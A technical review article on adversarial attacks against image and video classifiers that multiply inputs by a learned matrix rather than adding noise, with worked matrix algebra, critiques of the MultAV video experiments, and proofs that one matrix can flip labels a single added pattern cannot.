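# Adversarial attacks that apply a learned linear transformation to the input

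## Adversarial examples and the matrix algebra needed to follow them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's input that makes the model's output wrong while a person notices little or nothing. Most attacks add a small pattern of noise to the input. A few multiply the input by a learned matrix, a square table of numbers, so the change depends on the input's content. Researchers have tried multiplication on images, video, 3D point clouds and training data that its owner wants to protect.

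The usual target is an image classifier, a function that takes a vector x of D pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so D = 784. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so D = 3,072. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true label y. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

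Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed in this way. They looked for the shortest vector that, when added to an image, makes the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. These changes work because of their direction more than their size. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

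### Gradients and budgets

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input supplies that direction. It is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker computes it with the same calculus that training uses to adjust a network's weights, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

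altered input = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of size 0.05 and sums the results. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the directions are random instead, the sum typically shifts by only about 0.14, because most of the contributions cancel. On MNIST, the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

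Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Their attack is still used, but later evidence weakens this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption that a network is linear between an image and its altered version, and found more non-linearity in the attack direction than in a random one.

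A single step can overshoot or stop short. Projected gradient descent takes many small signed steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region around the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were so similar that they conjectured no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

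The permitted region is called the budget, and two kinds are common. The first caps the change to any single pixel value, usually at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. The second caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), usually at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two are far from equivalent, since a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while a length of 0.5 spread evenly allows only about 2.3/255 per value.

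Adversarial training is the main defence. In each round, an attack finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the training step then lowers the loss on the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with one-step attacks and cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained only on one-step attacks had no resistance to multi-step attacks. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step attacks, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images altered by a one-step attack and 45.8% of those altered by a twenty-step attack.

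Defences have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images, and the gap in clean accuracy is larger on harder datasets. Some of the gap comes from robust models using older designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design, robust models are on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and budget.

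All these figures assume a restricted attacker. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) lists the usual assumptions: the attacker knows the model completely, acts only after training, and may change an input only by adding a perturbation within the budget. A high score under these assumptions does not show how well the model resists an attacker who changes the input by some other operation.

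It also does not cover attacks on the training data. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these attacks "poisoning", and it uses "evasion" for attacks that alter the input to a finished model. Poisoning can also serve as protection. Someone may alter photographs before publishing them so that any model trained on them does badly on clean images. Such photographs are usually called "unlearnable data".

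### One pattern for every image

The attacks so far are image-specific, meaning that each image needs its own search. A universal perturbation is a single pattern b that works on most images, so attacking a new image only requires adding b to it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition still in use. The size of b must stay within a budget, and for a randomly drawn image x, the label of x + b must differ from the label of x with at least a chosen probability.

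Their algorithm builds b up gradually. It goes through a set of images, and whenever x + b still has its old label, it finds the smallest extra push that changes the label, adds the push to b, and shrinks b back into the budget. With at most 10 levels of change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. (This share, the fooling rate, counts every changed label, including those that were wrong to begin with, so it is not the same as the loss of accuracy.)

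In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) also look for one noise pattern that causes as many errors as possible while staying under a visibility limit, but they search without gradients. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 50 candidate patterns, combines and mutates the better ones, and penalises any candidate above the limit. The limit tightens during the search, and the algorithm switches to a new batch of 64 images every four generations so that the pattern does not specialise to one batch. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the pattern cut that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of networks not used in the search, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. All three are older, undefended models, which makes them fairly easy targets.

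Using one universal pattern for every image weakens an attack. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), a single pattern confined to a band of the picture made a detector of AI-generated images label about 35% of fakes as real, fewer than patterns fitted to each image did. A defender also has only one pattern to counter. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) retrained seven networks on a small set of clean images and cut the average success rate of universal patterns designed to force a chosen label from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points.

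### Measuring visible change

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues measure visibility by mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference at each pixel value averaged over all D values. Their pattern has an MSE below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, or a typical change of at most about 7 levels. MSEs from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same scale, because the same change has an MSE 65,025 times smaller when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

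MSE ignores where the differences fall and how they relate to the picture. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed structural similarity (SSIM) as an alternative. By structure they mean the strong dependence between neighbouring pixels, which carries the shapes of objects. SSIM compares two images window by window and averages the results. For one window, with means m and m′, standard deviations s and s′, and covariance c between the two versions, the usual formula is

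SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero (about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale). Identical windows score 1.

In a window of pixels with mean 120 and standard deviation 10, brightening every pixel by 15 gives an MSE of 225 but an SSIM of 0.993, because the pattern is intact. Adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 15 also gives an MSE of 225, but the SSIM drops to about 0.53. The same happens with whole pictures. Zhou Wang's slides to *Image Quality Assessment* show distorted copies of one photograph with MSEs between 215 and 225 and SSIMs from 0.671 to 0.989. An attack that rescales or blends pixels may therefore look much better on one measure than on the other, so results for such attacks need both.

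### Matrices on a two-pixel image

A two-pixel image can be written as the vector x = (0.8, 0.4). Let T be the matrix with rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). Each row gives the weights for one output pixel. The first output is 1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 and the second is 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so Tx = (0.9, 0.6). T adds a quarter of the neighbouring pixel's value to each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its matrix has 784 rows and 784 columns, or 614,656 entries.

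The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying an input by it leaves the input unchanged. A diagonal matrix also has zeros off the diagonal but can have any numbers on it. It scales each pixel by its own factor without mixing pixels, so it needs only D numbers, one per pixel.

The inverse of T, written T⁻¹, undoes it. Its rows are roughly (1.067, −0.267) and (−0.267, 1.067), and multiplying (0.9, 0.6) by it returns (0.8, 0.4). Some matrices have no inverse. If both rows are (0.5, 0.5), each output pixel is the average of the two inputs, so (0.8, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.5) both become (0.6, 0.6), and the original input can't be recovered from the output. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication, which is 1 for the averaging matrix and 2 for T.

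The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Its absolute value is the factor by which the matrix scales areas, and it is zero exactly when the matrix has no inverse. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation or a reflection. It preserves every length, and its inverse is its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. The rotation here acts on the list of pixel values as a point in space, which is different from turning the picture on its side.

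The singular values of T measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors. T maps the circle of vectors of length 1 to an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. T multiplies the length of vectors along (1, 1), where both pixels rise together, by 1.25, and the length of vectors along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, by 0.75. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the largest divided by the smallest is the condition number.

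| Matrix, by rows | Result for (0.8, 0.4) | Determinant | Singular values | Condition number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity: (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal: (1.1, 0), (0, 0.5) | (0.88, 0.2) | 0.55 | 1.1 and 0.5 | 2.2 |
| T: (1, 0.25), (0.25, 1) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.9375 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Rotation: (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
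| Near-average: (0.51, 0.49), (0.49, 0.51) | (0.604, 0.596) | 0.02 | 1 and 0.02 | 50 |
| Average: (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 1 and 0 | infinite |

The near-average matrix has an inverse, but the inverse can magnify small errors. Rounding to 256 levels can shift a stored value by up to about 0.002. If the first pixel moves up by that much and the second moves down by the same amount, the inverse magnifies the error fiftyfold and returns (0.9, 0.3) instead of (0.8, 0.4). The condition number is a better measure of this sensitivity than the determinant, which can be tiny even when a matrix is easy to invert. For example, a matrix that halves all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a determinant of about 10⁻²³⁶, yet doubling every pixel reverses it.

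Earlier work on added noise already used these tools. Szegedy and colleagues used the spectral norm of each layer of a network to bound how far the layer can stretch a small change to its input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a matrix from many images, where each column was the smallest change that gave one image a wrong label. Its singular values fell off quickly, which means that the changes lie mostly in a small number of directions. A random pattern built from the top 100 of those directions fooled a network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random pattern of the same length. These shared directions probably explain much of why one pattern can work on so many images.

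Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned in passing that rotating x by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples, though each image needs its own rotation. In 2022 Zamichos, Mygdalis and Pitas, in *Properties of Learning Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Data*, wrote the altered input as Tx + b and observed that existing attacks had kept T equal to the identity and learned only the noise pattern b. They set b to zero and learned the matrix T instead.

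## How multiplying an input differs from adding noise to it

A perturbation that changes an input x to Tx + b is additive if T = I, linear if b = 0, and affine if T and b both change the image. Linear attacks differ in which entries of T the attacker may change, and by how much.

### From one factor per pixel to a full matrix

A diagonal T gives pixelwise multiplication, in which the attacker chooses as many numbers as an added pattern has.

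A matrix that blurs an image must have non-zero entries off the diagonal. For example, replacing each pixel in the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Every row of the matrix holds the same three weights, shifted one place from the row above, so the non-zero entries form a band along the diagonal. This operation is a convolution, and the weights are its kernel. For a two-dimensional image, a 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, and the matrix has three bands because the pixels directly above and below are 28 places away in an MNIST image's list of values. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025), which searches for added noise that inflates a video quality score, names this kind of filtering as the alternative to addition.

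A 3×3 convolution uses the same nine weights at every pixel. If the weights can differ between pixels, transforming an MNIST image takes about 6,700 of them, or about 1% of the entries in a full matrix.

In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for a believable attack on photographs of the retina. They first multiplied each pixel by its own factor and capped how far the factors could stray from 1. The result looked like noise rather than the uneven lighting they wanted, and it seldom fooled any network except the one they had fitted it to. Next they made brighter and darker copies of the photograph and blended them at several levels of detail, choosing the blending weights to cause a wrong diagnosis. Finally they replaced each weight with a small kernel, so that neighbouring pixels contributed too. Once the weights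 are fixed, every step is linear, so the attack multiplies the photograph by a matrix, though a different one for each photograph. The kernels made the change more visible. The best SSIM (a measure of similarity to the original image) for the kernel version was 0.7, against 0.95 for the best of six added-noise attacks, while the version without kernels scored above all six.

### Turning or resampling a picture

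Rotating a picture by a few degrees also multiplies the list of pixel values by a matrix, although it seems only to move pixels around and leave their brightness alone. The usual procedure, as in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), finds where each pixel of the new picture came from in the old one. That point generally falls between pixels, so the procedure blends the four nearest ones according to their distance (bilinear interpolation). If the point lies a quarter of the way along one axis and halfway along the other, the four weights are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125.

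Those weights depend on the angle but not on the image's content, so each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels, with its weights in one row of T. *A polygon-based interpolation operator for super-resolution imaging* (Van der Walt and Herbst, 2012) gives this matrix for a rotation by 5° combined with a halving of the resolution, and no row has more than four non-zero entries. With the same limit, at least 99% of the matrix for a full-resolution MNIST image would be zeros.

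Rotating a square image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels. The rotation's matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it is orthogonal. At angles that aren't multiples of 90 degrees, each new pixel blends several old ones. This blurs the image slightly, so the matrix is not orthogonal.

Some earlier attacks used a T other than the identity, contrary to Zamichos and colleagues' observation. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that learns one flow field, a map of small pixel displacements, and one noise pattern, and applies both to every image. Resampling an image along a fixed flow field multiplies it by a matrix, so this attack has the form Tx + b with a T other than the identity. Zamichos and colleagues' contribution was to learn the entries of T directly, without requiring them to represent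 a movement of pixels.

In all these cases, an attacker has to clip any value that leaves the valid range after multiplying. Clipping is not linear, so the algebra is exact only for images where no pixel is clipped.

### The change depends on the input

The altered input can also be written as

Tx = x + (T − I)x

so a linear perturbation adds something after all, namely (T − I)x. For the matrix T with rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), the image (0.8, 0.4) changes by (0.1, 0.2) and the image (0.4, 0.8) by (0.2, 0.1). An added pattern would have changed both by the same amount. Halving an image's brightness also halves the change, and an entirely black image does not change at all, whatever T is.

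Pixelwise multiplication can't change black pixels, so on MNIST, where the background is black, it can alter only the strokes of the digit. A matrix with off-diagonal entries can also brighten the background by adding pixel values from the strokes to it.

The difference between multiplying and adding depends on which colour has the value zero. Many systems subtract an average image m from the input before passing it to the network. If the attacker multiplies after that subtraction, the result on the original scale is T(x − m) + m, which equals Tx + (m − Tm). The attack is then affine, with m − Tm as the added pattern. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the attacker halves each pixel, a black pixel goes from 0 to −0.5 after subtraction, to −0.25 after halving, and to 0.25 when the average is added back. So an attack that is purely multiplicative in one encoding is partly additive in another,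 and the two encodings may give different results.

A change to the input can depend on the input's values without growing with them. *T-MLA* (2025), an attack on neural image compression, adds noise to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different scales. The noise is smaller where a coefficient is large, roughly in proportion to exp(−|w|) for a coefficient w, so a coefficient of 3 receives about 5% of the nominal noise. Pixelwise multiplication, by contrast, changes large values most.

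### For a single image, a matrix reaches nothing new

Take any input x that is not entirely zero and any added pattern b. Write xᵀ for x laid out as a row, so that bxᵀ is the D by D matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th value of b times the j-th value of x. Now let

T = I + bxᵀ / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. Multiplying x by this matrix gives x + b(xᵀx)/‖x‖². Since xᵀx is the squared length of x, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly x + b.

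With x = (0.8, 0.4) and b = (0.05, −0.1), the squared length of x is 0.8 and the matrix T has rows (1.05, 0.025) and (−0.1, 0.95). Multiplying x by T gives (0.85, 0.3), the same as adding b. On the image (0.4, 0.8), the same matrix adds only 0.8 times b, because that image's dot product with x is 0.8 times the squared length of x.

An attacker with a budget is also limited in the size of the matrix T. If T − I has spectral norm at most r, T can change x by at most r‖x‖. Every change b of length up to r‖x‖ is possible, because the matrix bxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to b and has spectral norm ‖b‖/‖x‖. The reachable points are therefore exactly a ball around x with radius r‖x‖. No other matrix that maps x to b has a smaller norm. This is a special case of a result by Rigal and Gaches, which Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, use to measure how much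 a system of equations must change for a given approximate solution to become exact.

A classifier that withstands every added pattern of Euclidean length up to r‖x‖ on an image x therefore also withstands every matrix within r of the identity on that image. The two attacks differ only in their budgets, because the change allowed by a fixed r grows with the image's brightness. For a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 27.7, so the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5 corresponds to r = 0.018. On an image half as bright, the same r allows a change of only 0.25.

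Restricting the form of T shrinks the set of points it can reach. If T must be diagonal and each factor must stay within r of 1, each pixel can move by at most r times its own value, so the reachable points form a box inside the ball. In the two-pixel example, r = 0.125 is just enough for a full matrix to produce b = (0.05, −0.1), but a diagonal matrix with that r can move the second pixel by only 0.05. Higham and Higham studied this kind of restriction in general. Requiring the matrix to be symmetric does not increase the smallest spectral norm needed to reach a target. However, the smallest matrix is generally not Toeplitz (constant along each diagonal), which is the form a one-dimensional convolution requires. If the matrix has few free weights, it cannot reach some targets, however large its norm.

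Multiplying an image by a matrix T is equivalent to adding noise b only if each image has its own matrix. A single T applied to many images changes each one differently, which a single b can't do.

### Pixelwise multiplication of videos

*Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations* (Yang and Ji, 2019) multiplied each pixel by 0 or 1, blanking out the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. This was done to train better classifiers, and the masks were plainly visible. In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel (2021) used pixelwise multiplication to attack video classifiers. They took the idea from speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the signal in radar and ultrasound images.

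The method is projected gradient descent with multiplication in place of addition. Each step multiplies a pixel value by a factor slightly above 1 where the gradient is positive and divides it by the same factor where the gradient is negative. The method limits the ratio between the altered and original values instead of the usual difference, so neither altered/original nor original/altered may exceed a set limit. In the main experiment, the step factor was 1.01, the limit was 1.04 and the attack took five steps. Four steps in the same direction multiply a pixel value by 1.01⁴ = 1.0406, just over the limit.

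Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative attack into an additive one. Multiplying a value by 1.01 adds about 0.01 to its natural logarithm, and the ratio bound limits the total change in the logarithm to 0.039. A positive pixel value and its logarithm increase together, so the gradient has the same sign for both. The attack is therefore ordinary signed projected gradient descent on the logarithms of the pixel values, with the same limit for every pixel.

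In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) used the same logarithms to attack classifiers of chest X-rays. They multiplied each X-ray by a bias field, the gradual unevenness in brightness that real X-ray machines produce. When they let the attack choose every pixel's factor freely, it fooled the network but the result looked like noise, so they limited the logarithm of the field to a smooth polynomial surface that the attack could bend locally. On a ResNet50, the smooth version changed the diagnosis in 38.69% of cases, while most added-noise attacks changed it in 100%. The smooth version worked more often on networks not used in the search (7.57% and 14.05%, against at most 1.08% and 0.18% for added noise). Smoothness is a likelier cause of both differences than multiplication, since multiplication without it gave the noise-like result.

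In ordinary pixel values, a ratio bound and a flat cap give quite different allowances. Lo and Patel compared a factor of 1.04 with a flat allowance of 4 levels out of 255:

| Original pixel value | Range with a factor of 1.04 | Range with a flat allowance of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 only | 0 to 4 |
| 25 | 24.0 to 26.0 | 21 to 29 |
| 200 | 192.3 to 208.0 | 196 to 204 |

The flat cap allows larger changes than the ratio bound at pixel values below about 100, and smaller changes above that. If the attacker has to store the video in whole-number pixel values, the ratio bound prevents any change to pixels at 12 or below.

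Lo and Patel note that the difference between an original and an altered frame shows clear outlines of objects, and they argue that such signal-dependent noise is harder to defend against. Outlines are to be expected when the change allowed to each pixel is proportional to its brightness. But added noise fitted to one video also depends on that video, through the gradient, so dependence on the input doesn't by itself make multiplication more dangerous.

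### How much of the robustness gap comes from the budgets

Lo and Patel tested the attack on 3D ResNet-18, a small video classifier by current standards, using UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 kinds of human action. Accuracy fell from 76.90% on clean videos to 7.19% on multiplied ones. They then trained two defended versions of the network, one on multiplied videos and one on videos with added noise. When tested on multiplied videos, the first had an accuracy of 47.00% and the second 41.61%.

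Training on added noise recovered about 86% as much accuracy as training on multiplied videos did, leaving a gap of 5.39 points. The gap grew to between 11 and 12 points when the network included denoising layers, a defence designed for still images that also reduced accuracy on clean videos.

Part of this gap probably comes from the budgets. The network trained on added noise learned to resist changes of up to 4 levels, but the test changed a pixel at 200 by up to 8. A network would be expected to do worse on changes larger than those it trained on, whether they come from adding or multiplying. Lo and Patel say they set the additive attacks to "similar attacking strength", but they give no accuracy figures for those attacks, so readers can't check the match. They also did not train a network with a flat allowance of 10, which would cover every change that a factor of 1.04 can make within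 the valid range. Repeating the test on such a network would show how much of the gap is due to the size of the changes, though the harder training might itself lower accuracy.

The largest gap, 15.12 points, needs another explanation. It comes from attacks confined to a 10-pixel border around the video, where the change may be conspicuous. The multiplicative attack could change pixel values by a factor of up to 3.55, so a pixel at 25 could become anything from 7 to 89. The additive attack could change them by up to 255 levels, which is no limit. Every border the multiplicative attack could produce was therefore also available to the additive attack. Yet against the multiplicative attack, the network trained on the additive one scored 51.23%, while the network trained on the multiplicative one scored 66.35%. The additive network had to learn to resist much larger changes than the test contained,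 and the five-step attacks used in its training may rarely have produced borders like those in the test. Either would lower its score even if multiplication had no special effect.

The gaps are hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, the printed formula for the Euclidean version of the attack limits the Euclidean length of the list of ratios to 161, but an unaltered video already exceeds that limit if it has more than 25,921 (161²) pixel values, because its ratios are all 1. The formula is presumably a slip, so the budget behind that version's 6.29-point gap is unclear. Second, Lo and Patel tested the defended networks only on multiplied videos. If the network trained on multiplied videos did equally badly on added noise, the gaps would mostly reflect the familiar advantage of training on the attack used in the test.

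### Colour attacks, and noise that waits for a later change

Laidlaw and Feizi ran that kind of two-way test on a different non-additive attack. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, apply one function f to every pixel, so that an image (x₁, x₂, …) becomes (f(x₁), f(x₂), …). Pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. Their attack, ReColorAdv, fixes f at a grid of colours, interpolates between them, and requires similar colours to shift in similar ways. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger without attracting notice, and in the ordinary red-green-blue encoding they allow about 25 levels per channel. The results below are for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with a colour encoding closer to human perception and added noise of up to 8 levels:

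| Training | Clean images | Recoloured images | Images with added noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| On recoloured images | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| On images with added noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% |

Here, training on added noise protected better against recolouring than training on recoloured images did. So a non-additive attack does not always expose a weakness in training on added noise, which is another reason to be cautious about the gaps in the video experiments.

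Functional and linear perturbations overlap but are not the same. Brightening the whole image by a factor c is both, with f(x) = cx and T = cI. A diagonal T with unequal factors can map two equal pixels to different values, which no f can do. A nonlinear f, such as one that darkens mid-tones but leaves black and white unchanged, cannot be written as a matrix. An f can also turn an entirely black image grey, which no matrix can do.

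Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining a uniform change of brightness with small added noise can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose the brightness may change by up to 10% and each pixel by up to a further 0.03. Darkening (0.8, 0.4) by 10% and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.75, 0.36). Added noise alone can't produce this, since the second pixel moved by 0.04. Scaling both pixels by the same factor can't either, since the first fell by 6.25% and the second by 10%. The combined attack has the affine form Tx + b, but it can produce more images because it has two separate limits, since a full matrix with a large enough spectral norm could produce the same image without b.

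Some additive attacks involve a transformation but don't learn it. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) design a single noise pattern whose effect depends on how the image is later transformed. The attacker assigns each of three wrong labels to a setting, such as enlarging the image by half or reducing it to half its size, then searches for a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels and produces the assigned label at each setting. On a ResNet-50, the patterns succeeded in 95.17% of cases on average for resizing and 99.23% for blurring. On ViT-L-32, a transformer, the figures were 66.03% and 70.57%.

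Resizing and blurring are linear, so if the matrix T represents one of these changes, applied after b is added to x, the classifier receives T(x + b) = Tx + Tb. The attacker learns only b, even though the result has the form of an affine perturbation. T is an ordinary operation that does not change the label of a clean image, and someone other than the attacker may apply it. The other two transformations that Tan and colleagues tested, gamma correction (raising each pixel value to a power) and JPEG compression, are not linear, so no single matrix describes them.

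## Why one matrix can do more than one noise pattern

A matrix can do more than an added pattern when one perturbation has to work on every input. The algebra below is derived from first principles, except for the limit on added patterns, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) stated in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*.

### Two inputs that no single pattern can flip

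Suppose a system first subtracts the average input, so the data are centred on zero and values can be negative. Each input has two coordinates, and the classifier returns class A if the second is positive and class B if it is negative. It correctly labels (10, 1) as A and (−10, −1) as B.

An added pattern (b₁, b₂) changes the second coordinates to 1 + b₂ and −1 + b₂. Flipping the first label requires b₂ < −1, and flipping the second requires b₂ > 1, so no single pattern flips both.

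The matrix T with rows (1, 0) and (−0.12, 1) keeps the first coordinate and subtracts 12% of it from the second. It sends the inputs to (10, −0.2) and (−10, 0.2), and both labels are now wrong. T is a shear, and adding 12% of the first coordinate back to the second undoes it.

The shear changes the inputs by (0, −1.2) and (0, 1.2), which are the same pattern with opposite signs. The sign depends on the first coordinate, which is positive in one class and negative in the other. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a "universal direction" as a pattern that changes nearly every label if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each input. A two-class linear classifier has a direction that works on all inputs, but adding the same vector to every input changes only half the labels if the classes are balanced. A matrix can set the sign for each input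 automatically.

### The 50% floor

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the label. Adding the same noise pattern b to every input shifts every score by the same amount, w·b. If the scores rise, the positive class keeps all its correct labels, and if they fall, the negative class does. So if the classifier starts out right on all inputs and the classes are balanced, no added pattern can push its accuracy below 50%.

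Multiplying by T changes the weights instead. Since w·(Tx) = (Tᵀw)·x, the classifier gives Tx the same label that a classifier with weights Tᵀw would give x. In the example, the weights change from (0, 1) to (−0.12, 1). A matrix can therefore turn the decision boundary, whereas an added pattern can only shift it. When c = 0, the attacker can choose T so that Tᵀw points exactly opposite to w, which flips every label and reduces accuracy to zero.

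### How large the matrix must be

For inputs m and −m, the change in score, w·(T − I)m, has to outweigh the original score, w·m. The change is at most the product of the length of w, the spectral norm of T − I and the length of m. Flipping both inputs therefore requires

‖T − I‖ > |w·m| / (‖w‖ ‖m‖)

and for any norm above this limit, some matrix succeeds. The right-hand side is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and m. In the example it is 1/√101, or about 0.0995, and the shear has a norm of 0.12. The best matrix just above the limit moves each input by slightly more than 1, which is its distance from the boundary. An attack fitted to each input separately could not use a smaller change.

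Reversing the label of every possible input requires a matrix further from the identity. Tᵀw must be a negative multiple of w, so the spectral norm of T − I must exceed 1, since a norm of 1 is just enough to cancel w. The matrix T with rows (1, 0) and (0, −0.1) reverses every label, and its T − I has a norm of 1.1. Yet it moves the input (10, 1) by only 1.1, less than the shear does. The spectral norm measures the largest change to any input of length 1, so a matrix far from the identity may still change real images very little.

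The shear has a small norm because the classifier ignores the first coordinate, where the two classes differ most. A linear classifier trained on only these two inputs, with the usual penalty on large weights, would have weights parallel to m, so the cosine would be 1. A matrix would then need a norm above 1 to flip both labels. Small matrices therefore work best where the classes differ strongly in directions that the classifier hardly uses.

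The shear's effect also depends on how the data are centred. If both inputs are shifted by (20, 5), to (30, 6) and (10, 4), and the boundary moves to a second coordinate of 5, the same shear gives second coordinates of 2.4 and 2.8, so only the first label flips. Other matrices can still flip both labels, but only if the norm of T − I is above 0.69. If the attacker adds (0, 2.4) after the shear, the second coordinates become 4.8 and 5.2 and both labels flip. An attacker working on uncentred data may therefore gain a lot from an affine perturbation.

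If D images of D values each are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a single matrix T can change each one in any chosen way. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so one matrix can hold up to 3,072 separate attacks. But if two images are nearly identical and need different changes, T must magnify the small difference between them, which can make its norm very large. A matrix built this way also stores changes only for those images, and may have no useful effect on new ones.

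### The two gradients

To learn a universal pattern b, an attacker averages the input gradients g over the data. To learn T, the attacker averages the matrices gxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ, because input pixel j contributes Tᵢⱼxⱼ to output pixel i. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, the example gives:

| Input | Gradient for b | Gradient for T, by rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
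| (10, 1) | (0, −0.269) | (0, 0), (−2.69, −0.269) |
| (−10, −1) | (0, 0.269) | (0, 0), (−2.69, −0.269) |
| Sum | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (−5.38, −0.538) |

The gradients for b sum to zero, while those for T reinforce each other because both g and x change sign between the classes. Adding 0.02 times the summed gradient for T to the identity gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and roughly (−0.108, 0.989), which already flips both labels. A large enough b in either direction still makes one class wrong, but it makes the other class safer.

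Some methods for added patterns avoid this cancellation. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) attacks neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. One of its universal attacks follows the average gradient, and another takes its direction from a second-moment matrix. If that matrix averages ggᵀ, g and −g contribute equally to it. In the two-input example, the second attack would find the direction (0, 1), but the attacker would still have to add it with the same sign to every input, so the floor would remain.

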